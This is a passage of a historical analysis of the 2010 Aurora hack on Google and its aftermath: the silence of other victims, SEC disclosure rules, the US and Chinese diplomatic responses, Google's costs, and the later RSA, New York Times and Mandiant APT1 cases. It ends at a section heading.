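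The press named other companies that did not come forward. Citing congressional and industry sources, Cha and Nakashima (2010), in *Google China cyberattack part of vast espionage campaign, experts say*, listed Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical among the victims. Symantec replied that it was a regular target and was investigating. Northrop Grumman said it did not comment on specific attacks, Yahoo would not say whether it had been hit, and IT World Canada's reporter could not reach Dow. The list may contain mistakes, since a person with knowledge of the matter told Helft and Markoff that Yahoo did not think it had suffered the same attack as Google.

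More victims' names came out in February 2011, when the hacker-activists known as Anonymous broke into HBGary, the security company that had analyzed the Aurora malware, and published about 60,000 of its emails. In one of them Phil Wallisch, an HBGary engineer who had read Morgan Stanley's internal report, wrote that the bank had been "hit hard by the real Aurora attacks (not the crap in the news)". Goff reported that the bank guarded the details closely and that the emails did not show what the attackers had taken. The bank's spokeswoman would say only that it dealt with attempted break-ins "as a matter of conducting business".

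DuPont's case was more embarrassing because the company had denied being hacked. Riley and Forden (2011), in *Hacking of DuPont, J&J, GE Were Google-Type Attacks That Weren't Disclosed*, found in the emails that Google's attackers had also broken into DuPont, and that the FBI told its executives of a second break-in late in 2010. The emails also mentioned attacks on Disney, Sony, Johnson & Johnson and General Electric. Threatpost's *HBGary E-mails* counted all four as victims of Aurora, but the emails gave little detail about what the hackers had taken or how far they had got, so the evidence that these attacks were part of the same operation is much weaker than for Morgan Stanley or DuPont.

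### Why most of them kept quiet

Even a mild statement of support for Google caused trouble between Yahoo and its Chinese partner, the internet company Alibaba. On 13 January, Yahoo said it stood "aligned" with Google in finding such attacks "deeply disturbing", as quoted in Campaign Asia's *Alibaba raps Yahoo for Google China stance* (2010). Yahoo accused nobody and, as City A.M.'s *Yahoo's China partner slams it for supporting rival Google* noted, did not say whether hackers had targeted it. Three days later, Alibaba called the statement "reckless given the lack of facts in evidence" in an email to the news agency AFP that the Deccan Herald printed.

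Yahoo had closed its Chinese offices years earlier and sold much of its business there to Alibaba. But it still owned 39 percent of Alibaba, a stake that Shine's *Yahoo Google support 'reckless'* described as one of Yahoo's most valuable assets. A company with factories or customers in China had more to lose than Yahoo, and admitting that it had been hit by the same break-in as Google could look like joining Google's accusation.

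The law didn't compel them to speak either, because each listed company decided for itself whether a theft was material. Baker Hughes, an oil-drilling company and a client of HBGary, admitted to Riley and Forden that intruders had breached its networks in a later wave of attacks on energy firms. It had not told the regulator because it judged that the break-in was not material. Outsiders can't easily dispute that judgement, because the damage from a copied design or bid depends on how a competitor later uses it.

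Companies that disclose a break-in may also get sued. Michael Perino, a professor of securities law, said in Gulf News' *Cyber-disclosure norms become rule* that disclosure could bring investor lawsuits and action by the regulator, and could reveal a company's weak points to competitors. In January 2012, Amazon told customers of its shoe retailer Zappos that thieves had taken their data, and by March some of them had sued. The victims of Aurora had mostly lost different things, but their lawyers would have worried that disclosure would lead to lawsuits. Some victims also depended on their customers' trust. Symantec and Juniper sold security products, and Morgan Stanley advised on mergers whose details its clients wanted to keep secret.

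Many companies also could not have said what the hackers had stolen. Executives feared that investors and regulators would ask this after an announcement, according to Riley and Forden, who drew on the emails and on interviews with security experts. QinetiQ, a British defence company, learned of a break-in only after the FBI noticed suspicious traffic. HBGary's investigators kept finding malicious software from early 2009 on QinetiQ's machines, and one wrote in September 2010 that it might be "a matter of them never having left". A company in that position can't honestly say what it has lost or that the theft is over.

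Some information about the break-ins was shared privately even when victims said nothing in public. HBGary gave its technical findings to other security firms and got information about undisclosed break-ins in return. Its investigators also followed the trail from QinetiQ to a control server that seemed to be directing attacks on at least three other Pentagon contractors, and its chief executive alerted the FBI. One victim's evidence could thus help others without lawsuits or a quarrel with Beijing. But the exchange depended on companies' willingness to hand over evidence, and General Electric was so nervous about disclosure that its lawyers reviewed whether HBGary could have the malware from its network. Investors and customers learned nothing from the exchange. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had led a Senate task force on the subject, complained that companies preferred to "eat the harm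 that was done to them".

Given what they knew, most victims were probably better off staying silent. Google's post had already warned the public, so another company would have added little by speaking and would still have taken on the full risk. But silence works only if every adviser the victim hires keeps the secret, and the HBGary leak showed that advisers can be attractive targets themselves.

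### What defenders gained, and what the copycats gained

Other defenders soon wanted the technical details that Google had left out. On 13 January, *Google's response to being attacked by China* (Esler, 2010) pointed readers of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer service that tracks attacks, to Google's post. One reader replied that their organisation had received a large wave of targeted emails a couple of weeks earlier, and asked what the emails to Google had looked like, to see whether the two were related.

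Adobe's notice misled some people about how the attackers got in. People also call its PDF software "Adobe", and the notice was worded like Google's post. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Clearing some things up about Adobe* (2010) admitted guessing from this that the attackers had used a malicious PDF file. iTnews' *Adobe distances itself from Google hack* reported that Adobe had to publish a second post, saying it had no evidence that the attackers had got in through its Reader program. The guess was reasonable, since the same attackers had used such files before, but it drew attention away from the browser.

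The useful information came on 14 January, when McAfee published an analysis identifying the unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer and Microsoft confirmed it in an advisory. The governments of Germany, France and Australia then advised people to use a different browser until Microsoft fixed the flaw. They treated every version as potentially vulnerable, although Microsoft had seen attacks only on version 6. Their caution had some basis, since the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi warned that even version 8, the newest, was unsafe on older releases of Windows XP.

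Microsoft released the patch on 21 January, seven days after its advisory and nine after Google's post. It also admitted that it had known about the flaw since September. It had therefore left the flaw open for at least nearly four months, but fixed it within about a week of the public learning that attackers were using it.

Microsoft may have acted so quickly partly because it learned about the attacks, which Google or McAfee could have reported to it in private. It may also have had a fix well under way. But three governments told their citizens to stop using Internet Explorer, which put a kind of pressure on Microsoft that a private report could not. Everyone who used the browser benefited from the patch, including people who had never heard of Aurora.

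The publicity also helped other attackers. The working exploit became public within days of the advisory, after someone uploaded a copy to Wepawet, a service at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that analyzes suspicious web pages. It soon became part of Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a network's defences. George Kurtz of McAfee warned that criminals could now use it too. The security company Websense found malicious websites that used the same code, and on 19 January it identified more. According to AhnLab, a South Korean antivirus company, the address of one of these sites spread through a messaging service popular there.

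Before 14 January a small group of attackers had used the flaw against chosen companies, and for about a week afterwards anyone could use it against any target. Websense described the public use as "limited", however, and the patch ended the risk for those who installed it. Google's post did not directly lead others to copy the attack, because it had not mentioned the flaw. The risk came from the technical details, which defenders also needed. Publishing them was probably worth the risk here, because Microsoft could fix the flaw quickly and send the fix to everybody.

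The victims gained less from the publicity. The control servers had gone offline on 4 January, before Google published anything, though investigators still saw related attacks in February. Knowing about the browser flaw could help a company find out how the intruders had got in, but not get back any code they had copied.

### What changed in the rules

Google's disclosure also gave American politicians an example to cite. In May 2011 Senator John Rockefeller, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to explain what companies must tell investors about break-ins. Insurance Journal's *SEC Asks Companies to Disclose Cyber Attacks* (2011) linked the growing urgency to breaches at Google, the defence company Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon, so Google's was one influence among several. The SEC's staff published guidance that October, which Rockefeller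 said "changes everything".

The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) set out the staff's views on how existing law applied to break-ins. The staff stated that it was not a rule and that the commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved it. Companies still decided what was material, but a company that had already suffered a material attack could not just warn investors that one might happen. If thieves took material intellectual property and the effects were likely to be material, the company should describe the property and the effect on its finances. It did not have to publish details that would give attackers a "roadmap" into its network. If Google's loss had counted as material under this guidance, describing what was stolen only as "intellectual property" would probably have been too vague.

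Many companies still kept quiet about break-ins. TaoSecurity's *SEC Guidance Is a Really Big Deal* (2012) quoted a report that at least half a dozen major American companies had not admitted to theirs. The post suggested that pressure to disclose might come from inside companies, because the SEC had just opened an office that could reward whistleblowers, and security staff who disagreed with their managers could report a breach to it.

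The SEC then began writing to individual companies, sending dozens of letters in 2012. Treasury & Risk's *SEC Pushes for Cyber Disclosure* (2012) said the guidance had become a de facto rule for at least six companies. Amazon resisted, arguing that Zappos did not contribute material revenue, but gave in when the SEC staff persisted. In July it told investors about breaches at unnamed subsidiaries. Peter Henning, a former SEC lawyer, told Gulf News that companies comply because answering a complicated letter could cost $250,000 and "it's easier to put a line in your 10-Q", the quarterly report to investors.

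Google was one of the six, although it had already disclosed its break-in and had filed a formal report of the attack with the SEC on 13 January 2010, the day after the blog post. Its annual report for 2011 still described breaches as something that might happen. On 2 May 2012 the SEC's staff sent Google six comments, five of them about a plan to issue a new class of shares. In the sixth, they asked Google to state in its next quarterly report "that in the past you have experienced attacks". Segre (2012), Google's outside lawyer, quoted the request in full in his reply two days later and said Google would comply.

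Gulf News reported that Google had agreed to repeat what it had disclosed about the China-based hackers. The SEC's staff had asked for much less, and Google supplied about that much. In its *Form 10-Q* for the second quarter of 2012, Google wrote that it experienced cyber attacks "on a regular basis" and that unauthorized parties "have obtained, and may in the future obtain," access to its data or its users' data. This was more candid than a warning about what might happen, but it didn't mention 2009, China or stolen code, all of which the press had reported two years earlier. The SEC did not set a deadline for reporting individual material incidents until it adopted a rule in 2023.

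## How the United States and China responded, and what the disclosure cost Google

Hillary Clinton could respond on the day of Google's post because the company had briefed the State Department in advance. In a four-sentence statement, printed in full in *Google and China* (Anderson, 2010), she called Google's account "allegations" that raised "very serious concerns and questions". She said the United States looked to the Chinese government for an explanation, but did not say whether her department believed Google.

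### What Washington said

Other officials were just as careful over the next few days. In remarks published in eWeek's *Google, U.S. Rhetoric Leaves China Unmoved*, Commerce Secretary Gary Locke used the same wording as the White House and left the attribution to Google. He added that the intrusion should be "equally troubling" to the Chinese government, which treated Beijing as another injured party. State Department spokesman P.J. Crowley said he deferred to Google for the details of its decision, according to International Business Times' *U.S. and Google take hard line on China Web censorship*. He would say only that every country, including China, had to keep its part of the network secure. Clinton's aide Alec Ross told reporters that the State Department was "not the foreign policy arm of Google", Space Daily reported.

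On Friday 15 January, Crowley announced a démarche, a formal message that a diplomat usually delivers in person. The message would ask China how the incident had happened and what the government planned to do about it, and he expected it to go out early the next week, according to International Business Times' *U.S. to send formal message to China on Google case*. Six days later, RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, was still reporting that the department planned to send it.

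Clinton gave a long-planned speech, *Internet Freedom* (Clinton, 2010), on 21 January. Most of it was about censorship and free expression around the world, and she mentioned Google in only a few sentences near the end. She asked the Chinese authorities to conduct "a thorough review of the cyber intrusions" and to make the results transparent. Elsewhere she said that countries or individuals who carry out cyber attacks "should face consequences and international condemnation", but she did not say that this applied to China. She was more direct about censorship, naming China alongside Tunisia and Uzbekistan.

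After the speech, a woman from a technology trade association asked what the department would do if the Chinese government jailed an American company's staff in China for resisting its demands for information. Google's leaders had feared something similar when they drafted their post. Clinton said only that the department would "speak out on those individual cases" and that she hoped for a candid conversation with Beijing.

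The day after Google's post, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said the company was "to be commended" and should serve as an example to businesses and governments (Pelosi, 2010, *Pelosi Statement on Google Announcement on China*).

### What did not follow

The US government did not impose sanctions over the break-in at Google, and no department formally and publicly attributed it to the Chinese state. Prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with it. On 2 February, the director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee his yearly survey of threats. The survey, *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Blair, 2010), opened with cyber attacks and called the intrusions at Google "a wake-up call", but did not say who was responsible.

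American officials had blamed China for hacking before. James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military, testified to a congressional commission that in August 2006 the Pentagon said hostile civilian units operating inside China had attacked its unclassified network and downloaded up to 20 terabytes of data. In 2011, the US counterintelligence office called Chinese actors the world's "most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage". But officials were much more reluctant to name China as the culprit in a particular theft from a company than to blame it for attacks on the government or for its conduct in general.

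The White House mostly left it to Congress and private security firms to name China publicly until March 2013, according to Time's *Hack Attack*. That month the national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, complained of large-scale theft of business secrets by hackers in China. Shortly before his speech, in her last days in office, Clinton was still saying that "we have to begin making it clear to the Chinese" that the United States would act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Do About Chinese Cyber Espionage* noted that the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith found the word "begin" puzzling, because officials said they had already raised the matter with China many times. The first US charges against Chinese officers for hacking companies came in 2014 and concerned other victims.

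The U.S. government may have lacked proof about Google, or had proof it could not publish without exposing its sources. Chris Nelson, who wrote a Washington newsletter, believed it had evidence that some hacks came from within official Chinese bodies. Inter Press Service quoted him wondering whether it would put that evidence on record at the World Trade Organization. If the attackers did reach Google's database of surveillance orders, American counterintelligence officers had their own reasons to keep the investigation out of the newspapers. The United States also spied on foreign networks, which made it awkward to condemn spying as such. The public evidence doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

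Because Google spoke first, U.S. officials could treat the accusation as Google's own and ask Beijing about it without taking a position themselves. This also let the government discuss Chinese hacking in public without revealing any intelligence. Google got sympathy and a diplomatic inquiry. A company that goes public to pressure its government into acting should probably not expect more, although this is only one case, and Washington also wanted China's cooperation on many other matters in 2010.

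### Confidential help from the National Security Agency

Google also privately sought technical help. On 4 February 2010 the Washington Post, citing unnamed cybersecurity experts, reported that the company was working out an agreement with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems. According to AFP's summary of the report, *Google, US intel to team up to fight cyberattacks* (2010), Google had approached the agency shortly after the attacks. The NSA would help Google analyze the attacks, look for weaknesses in its hardware and software, and judge how capable the attackers were. Google would share the types of malicious code it had found but not its proprietary data. If signed, this would be Google's first formal agreement to share information with the agency.

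The news worried privacy advocates, because Google held the email of millions of people and the NSA's main work was surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on the day the report appeared. The request asked for any cyber security agreement between Google and the agency, and for their communications about Gmail, including any about Google's earlier decision not to encrypt Gmail traffic by default.

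On 10 March the NSA replied that it would neither confirm nor deny having such records, an answer lawyers call a Glomar response. EPIC sued, lost in the district court and appealed.

The appeals court ruled for the NSA on 11 May 2012 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (Brown, 2012). It relied on a 1959 law that exempts the agency from disclosing anything about its activities. The NSA checks for security flaws in commercial software that the government uses. The court reasoned that saying whether the agency had records about Google's security might reveal whether it had investigated a threat to Google's products and considered it serious. The law protects that information, so the agency could refuse to answer and did not have to search its files.

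EPIC had argued that messages Google sent on its own initiative were not an activity of the NSA. Brown replied that it didn't matter who started the conversation, because any relationship with a private company was an activity of the agency. Brown added that companies might "hesitate or decline" to contact the NSA if a records request could expose them. EPIC also pointed out that newspapers had widely reported the cooperation, but the court answered that press reports could not waive the agency's right to secrecy, and that the agency had never officially acknowledged working with Google.

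The ruling therefore shows that a company can ask the NSA for help without much risk that a records request will reveal it, but it does not establish that the NSA helped Google. The 1959 law covers only the NSA, so a company that turns to the FBI cannot rely on it. The law also doesn't stop leaks, and newspapers reported Google's approach to the NSA within about three weeks of Google's post.

So Google used both public disclosure and confidential cooperation. The post warned users, while the NSA could examine malicious code and network weaknesses that Google would have been unwise to publish. Blair seemed most interested in confidential cooperation. He told the senators that companies that promptly report intrusions "to government authorities" greatly help the government understand the threat, but he did not ask companies to tell the public.

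### How China answered

At first, Chinese officials said little about the hacking. At a press conference on 19 January, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Ma Zhaoxu about Google's post. He replied that the internet in China was open, and that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law and respect local traditions. "Google is no exception," he said, according to CECC's translation.

Other Chinese officials played down the dispute. Yao Jian of the commerce ministry told reporters that whatever Google decided would not affect trade with the United States, according to International Business Times' *China plays down Google dispute but U.S. concerned*. Hours before Clinton's speech, the vice foreign minister, He Yafei, said the matter was a disagreement between Google and the government over censorship law and had nothing to do with relations between the two countries.

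Chinese media were less restrained and portrayed Google as a servant of the White House. Inter Press Service's *U.S.: Clinton Criticises China over Internet Censorship* (2010) relayed the charge that Google was a tool for imposing America's political will and values abroad. Reports two weeks later that Google was cooperating with the NSA must have encouraged people who wanted to believe this.

Chinese officials became harsher after Clinton spoke. The foreign ministry said her words were "against the facts" and damaged relations, according to eWeek's *China to Clinton*. A state-run newspaper accused her of "information imperialism", according to PBS's *U.S., China Spar Over Internet Freedom*, while Google praised the speech. On 24 January a spokesman for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told Xinhua, the official news agency, that any accusation of government involvement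 in cyber attacks, explicit or not, was "groundless" and meant to denigrate China (*Accusation of Chinese government's participation in cyber attack "groundless"*, 2010). This sequence suggests that Beijing could treat Google's post as a commercial quarrel but felt obliged to answer the US secretary of state.

Meanwhile, Google and the Chinese government were discussing whether Google.cn could run without filters. In its post of 22 March, Google wrote that officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. It then began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its Hong Kong site, where Chinese censorship law did not apply, and served them uncensored results in the simplified characters that mainland readers use. Google called this "entirely legal" and admitted that China could block the site at any time. It kept its researchers and some sales staff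 in the country, and repeated that they had played no part in the decision.

The automatic redirect from Google.cn to Google's Hong Kong site lasted about three months. Google needed a government licence to keep operating Google.cn, and the licence was due for renewal at the end of June. Officials objected to the redirect, so Google replaced it with a page on which users had to click a link to reach the Hong Kong site. In July Google announced that China had renewed the licence. The compromise let Google keep a legal presence in China without filtering its results, but users of the Chinese address were no longer sent automatically to an uncensored search engine.

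### What it cost Google

One estimate gave Google 36 percent of the Chinese search market, but the Washington Post, in a report CECC cited, put Baidu's share at more than twice Google's. The two figures can't rest on the same measure, because the shares would add up to more than 100 percent. The difference is probably because some researchers counted searches and others counted advertising revenue.

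Google's estimated share of Chinese search revenue fell from about 36 percent in the last quarter of 2009 to about 31 percent in the first quarter of 2010, and to about 20 percent by the end of that year. Baidu's share rose over the same period from just under 60 percent to about 75 percent.

Estimates of Google's annual revenue in China ranged from $300 million to $600 million, the higher figure being one analyst's guess in Anderson's article. That was 1.3 to 2.5 percent of Google's total 2009 revenue of about $23.7 billion, and Google could hope to keep the part that came from exporters. The larger cost was probably the growth it gave up in a fast-expanding market, but nobody can measure this well because Google might have kept losing ground to Baidu anyway.

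Investors seem to have made a similar judgement. On the first trading day after the post, Google's shares fell by less than 1 percent while Baidu's rose by more than 10 percent.

Google also risked losing the trust of companies that kept their mail and documents on its servers. Dave Girouard, who ran that business, published a separate post on 12 January to reassure them. In the parts Anderson quoted, Girouard wrote that the attack was "not an assault on cloud computing" and that Google believed customers' data remained secure. He admitted that the attack "may understandably raise some questions". The small fall in the share price suggests investors did not expect many of these customers to leave.

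It is difficult to say how much of the cost came from naming China and how much from ending censorship, because Google announced both in the same post. Investors learned of the theft, the link to China and the possible withdrawal at once, so share prices can't be used to separate the two effects. Market shares don't separate them cleanly either. Google lost about five points in the first quarter of 2010, although its filters were running until nine days before the quarter ended. The accusation may have caused that loss, but so may the news that Google.cn might close, which gave advertisers reason enough to move their money to Baidu. Google's position had also been weakening before the post. CECC mentioned reports that browsers had sent users who typed in Google's address to Baidu.

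The behaviour of Chinese officials is better evidence. They denied the hacking, but they always made Google's business conditional on its obeying censorship law. No official is known to have demanded that Google withdraw its claim about the attack, and the government renewed Google's licence even though Google had not withdrawn the claim.

Google named a Chinese location again in June 2011, but this time it changed nothing about its business in China. It reported a campaign to collect the passwords of hundreds of Gmail users, including senior US officials and Chinese activists, and said the campaign appeared to come from Jinan, a city in eastern China. According to Scientific American's *Cyber War-of-Words Escalation*, Xinhua objected that Google was indirectly accusing the government, and quoted a researcher at a Chinese military academy who thought Google's post might renew the quarrel.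 There is no clear sign that Google also suffered a commercial penalty, but by 2011 it had much less business left in China to punish, which weakens the comparison with 2010.

Most of Google's commercial loss therefore probably came from ending censorship, and accusing hackers in China seems to have brought it mainly some hostile press. The data don't support a figure for either effect. They are also weak evidence about a company that has factories in China or depends on Chinese customers, since officials would have more ways to punish it for an accusation.

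### What Google changed afterwards

In the post disclosing the attack, Drummond wrote that Google had already used what it learned to make "infrastructure and architectural improvements", but he did not describe them. The State Department circulated the post that evening (Sullivan, 2010, *Google to Pull Out of China*).

Almost immediately after the disclosure, in January 2010, Google turned on encryption for all Gmail users' connections between their browsers and Google, which had previously been optional. This encryption stops someone on the same network, or a government that controls the lines, from reading mail as it travels. It would not have stopped the break-in at Google or the theft of activists' passwords.

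In the years after the attack, Google built a system called BeyondCorp, which dealt more directly with how the intruders had spread from one infected machine. Like most companies, Google had trusted computers inside its office network more than those outside, which had helped the attackers. BeyondCorp, which Google described publicly from 2014, gives a computer no special rights for being on the company's network. Each time an employee tries to open an internal program, the system first checks who the employee is, whether the company has registered the device and whether its software is up to date. An intruder who controls one employee's computer can still do whatever that employee is allowed to do, but has a harder time reaching everything else.

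Google could have made all these changes without disclosing the break-in publicly, because they came from the attack and its own investigation. Disclosure left Google free to tell other companies why it had built BeyondCorp, and many of them later adopted the same approach under the name "zero trust".

Google's later warnings to users resulted partly from its decision to disclose the break-in. In 2010 it contacted Tenzin Seldon through her university. From June 2012 it displayed a warning inside the accounts of people it believed state-sponsored attackers were targeting, with advice on how to protect themselves. Google did not tell these users which state it suspected, and it declined to explain how it knew, because doing so would have helped the attackers.

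## Victims and investigators name the attackers, 2011 to 2016: RSA, The New York Times and the APT1 report

On 17 March 2011, fourteen months after Google's post, the security company RSA told its customers that intruders had stolen information about SecurID, its best-known product. RSA did not say who the intruders were. In January 2013 the New York Times said Chinese hackers had broken into its network. Three weeks later Mandiant, which had investigated that break-in for the Times, accused a specific unit of the Chinese army of stealing data from 141 organisations.

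### RSA warns its customers

A SecurID token is a small device that shows a new number every minute or so. An employee logs in with that number and a password, so a thief with only the password can't get in. The token computes each number from a secret value stored inside it, and the employer's server checks the number using a copy of that value. A thief who had the secret values and knew which token belonged to whom could compute the numbers himself.

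RSA did not say whether the intruders had taken the secret values. In an open letter, RSA (2011) wrote that it had found "an extremely sophisticated cyber attack in progress". Art Coviello, its executive chairman, was confident that the stolen information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on any customer, but warned that it might "reduce the effectiveness" of the product, according to Redmondmag's *RSA SecurID Security Tokens Compromised by Hackers* (2011). Both statements could be true even if the secret values were gone, because the thief would still need a user's password, so customers couldn't tell from the letter how far to trust their tokens. Many companies had reason to worry, because RSA had more than 70 percent of the market and had shipped some 25 million devices, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Breach Leaves Customers Bracing for Worst*.

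RSA was more open about how the intruders got in. Uri Rivner, who worked on new technologies there, soon explained it in a blog post, which *'Tricked' RSA Worker Opened Backdoor to APT Attack* summarised. An employee retrieved an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" from a junk-mail folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash. Other companies could learn from this, but RSA's customers needed to know what had been stolen.

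Coviello did not name a country either, but he called the attack an "advanced persistent threat". Many people in the industry used that term almost as a synonym for Chinese hackers, so specialists could take it as a hint.

In late May attackers tried to break into Lockheed Martin, the American defence company. In early June RSA confirmed that they had used information stolen from RSA in March. According to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*, there were rumours of similar attacks on other weapons makers, and Northrop Grumman suspended all remote access to its network. Coviello now offered new tokens to customers "typically focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks". For banks and other businesses with many consumers, he proposed extra checks on risky logins.

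By then, RSA's customers had spent nearly three months using tokens that may have been compromised. Like Google, RSA may have had a sound security reason to be vague. *RSA warns SecurID customers after company is hacked* reported that RSA had also sent customers steps for strengthening their systems. But a customer that knew the secret values might have been stolen could have demanded new tokens in March.

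### The New York Times reports its own break-in

In October 2012 the New York Times was about to publish an investigation by David Barboza, its Shanghai bureau chief, into the wealth of relatives of Wen Jiabao, China's prime minister. Chinese officials had warned that the story would "have consequences". On 24 October the paper's executives asked AT&T, which monitored its network, to watch for unusual activity, and AT&T found some the next day, as the article went online. The paper briefed the FBI and tried to remove the intruders. They were still inside on 7 November, so the paper hired Mandiant.

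*Hackers in China Attacked The Times for Last 4 Months* (Perlroth, 2013) reports that investigators traced the break-in to 13 September. The hackers looked around for at least two weeks before they found the server that held every employee's scrambled password. They used cracked passwords to get into the computers of 53 people. They also wrote software to search the mail server for the messages and documents of Barboza and of Jim Yardley, a former Beijing bureau chief. They apparently wanted the names of Barboza's sources, although he had worked from public company records. The paper's antivirus software caught one of the 45 malicious programs they installed.

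The Times let the hackers carry on while investigators looked for every back door. Missing one could leave the hackers with access. Months after the US Chamber of Commerce thought it had cleaned up a 2011 break-in, it discovered that a thermostat and a printer were still communicating with computers in China. Perlroth wrote that the Times let the hackers work for four months, but it learned of them only on 25 October, so it can have watched them for only about three. On the night of the US presidential election, the hackers were especially active, and senior editors feared that they might shut down publishing. The paper later blocked the outside computers the hackers had used, replaced the compromised machines and changed every password before telling the public.

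Google had implied that the Chinese government was involved, but the Times was much more direct. It called the attackers Chinese hackers and wrote that they used methods some consultants had associated with the Chinese military. Investigators recognised the malware as a strain used in earlier attacks from China. The hackers had come in through computers at American universities, and the experts said the Chinese military had used the same machines to attack defence contractors. The hackers usually started work at 8 a.m. Beijing time. Mandiant attributed the break-in to a group it called APT12, which AT&T and the FBI were also tracking under their own names.

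Mandiant's chief security officer, Richard Bejtlich, told Perlroth that no single attack would have justified blaming the military. The argument depended on the same group attacking one victim after another, in a pattern of targets that would interest a government. Perlroth supported it by citing the tracing of Google's attackers to two Chinese schools, a weak precedent because investigators had since come to doubt it. China's defence ministry told the paper that accusing the military without solid proof was "unprofessional and baseless".

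The Times's executive editor, Jill Abramson, said there was no evidence that the hackers had accessed or copied sensitive emails or files from the reporting on the Wen family, although they had been in both reporters' email accounts. A spokesman for Bloomberg News confirmed only that hackers had tried to break in, but a person with knowledge of its internal investigation told Perlroth that they had infected some employees' computers after it wrote about the relatives of Xi Jinping, China's next leader.

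In *New York Times Hacked by China*, Schneier thought the break-in was not very different from GhostNet or the attacks on Google. It drew so much attention, he wrote, because hacking a newspaper leads to a 2,400-word newspaper story. The Times had put a reporter with the security team while the team watched the intruders. The paper could turn its break-in into an exclusive, which most victims can't do, so its openness is weak evidence of how other companies will behave.

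### What Mandiant published

On 19 February 2013, *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced a report on a different group, the most prolific of more than 20 that Mandiant had traced to China. Mandiant was not a victim itself, and none of the victims signed the accusation. In January 2010, the month of Google's post, Mandiant had written that the Chinese government might authorise such break-ins but that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". In 2013 it said it had the evidence to change that assessment, all of it unclassified.

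Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes thefts since 2006 from at least 141 organisations in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States. The thieves took blueprints, manufacturing processes, price lists, business plans and executives' email. In one case they copied 6.5 terabytes of compressed data over ten months. They stayed in a network for an average of 356 days, based on the 91 victims for which Mandiant could calculate this, and their longest stay was 1,764 days. These figures cover only what Mandiant saw, mostly at its own clients, and it presented them as a minimum.

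The APT1 report publicly accused the attacker without naming the victims. It tied 2,551 internet domain names to the group and published 2,046 of them, withholding those that would have identified a target. Each victim could therefore stay silent, as most of the other Aurora victims had done.

Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, including domain names, file fingerprints and encryption certificates, and described over 40 families of malware. Google's post had contained no indicators.

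Mandiant had traditionally kept such findings private, and it called the decision to publish "painstaking". It wanted to stop people from dismissing these attackers as uncoordinated criminals. But it expected reprisals from China, and it expected the attackers to change their methods after reading the report, which would make them harder to track. Publishing also had an obvious commercial benefit, since Mandiant sold services to companies that feared such attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) noted that the report came out the week before the RSA conference, the industry's trade fair, but found it far too detailed to be mere publicity.

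### From network addresses to an army unit

Mandiant started by examining how the hackers reached their victims, which was rarely by connecting directly. They first took over third parties' computers, often in the United States, and worked through those so that an attack seemed to come from somewhere harmless. Mandiant calls these machines hop points. It could observe activity on some of them, and so could see who was connecting to them.

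Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to hop points through Remote Desktop, a Microsoft program for operating a distant computer. The logins came from 832 network addresses, of which 817 were in China, nearly all in four large networks in Shanghai. Remote Desktop also sends the user's keyboard layout to the distant computer, and in 1,849 of the sessions that layout was for simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China.

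A second tool, HTRAN, gave even clearer results. It runs on a hop point and forwards a victim's data to an address the hacker types in. The data arrives only if that address is correct. Mandiant saw the hackers use HTRAN 767 times with 614 addresses, and 613 of those addresses were in the same four Shanghai networks. The registration records of two of the networks listed a contact address in Pudong, a district in the east of the city.

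Next came the individuals. China's internet filters block Facebook and Twitter, so some of the hackers logged in to their personal accounts from the hop points, where Mandiant could see them. It described three people by their nicknames:

- UglyGorilla had asked on a Chinese military forum in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". That October he registered a domain that the group was still using in 2013, and he signed a piece of malware in 2007. An account with his nickname on a Chinese programmers' site gave the name Wang Dong.
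- DOTA created dozens of email accounts for deceiving targets. When Google sent a verification code to a Shanghai mobile number, he typed it in within seconds, so he probably had the phone with him.
- SuperHard wrote malware, and had given his location as Pudong. Mandiant thought his name was Mei Qiang, but found several people with that name and the same apparent birth year.

In February 2011, the same month it broke into HBGary, Anonymous published the accounts of a hacking forum. The leak helped Mandiant identify two of the hackers, UglyGorilla and SuperHard, who had registered there from IP addresses in APT1's Shanghai networks.

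Mandiant's last step was to find an organisation that fitted, and it chose Unit 61398, the cover name for the Second Bureau of the army's Third Department, which handles signals intelligence. The Project 2049 Institute, a research group, wrote in 2011 that the unit appeared to be the department's main one targeting the United States and Canada. The unit recruited people with English and computer skills and had a twelve-storey building on Datong Road in Pudong. Mandiant also found an internal memo from China Telecom, the state-owned phone company, about giving the unit fibre-optic connections because "national defense construction is important".

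Mandiant compared APT1 with Unit 61398 and found that they matched in mission, methods, scale, expertise, location and infrastructure. It concluded that they were the same organisation. The only alternative it allowed was that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers with similar resources was doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

The later links in this chain are weaker. The network evidence that the operators worked from Shanghai is strong, because it comes from thousands of observations over two years and the HTRAN addresses had to be genuine, and the phone supports it independently. But Mandiant did not trace a connection to the building or show that any of the three hackers served in the unit. The China Telecom memo shows that the unit existed and needed fast connections, but any signals intelligence bureau would need them. Mandiant also read one shared password,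 "2j3c1k", as shorthand for the Second Bureau, Third Division, First Section, which is an ingenious guess. SuperHard had offered online to write malicious programs for money, which fits a freelancer at least as well as a soldier.

### Carr's criticism and the replies

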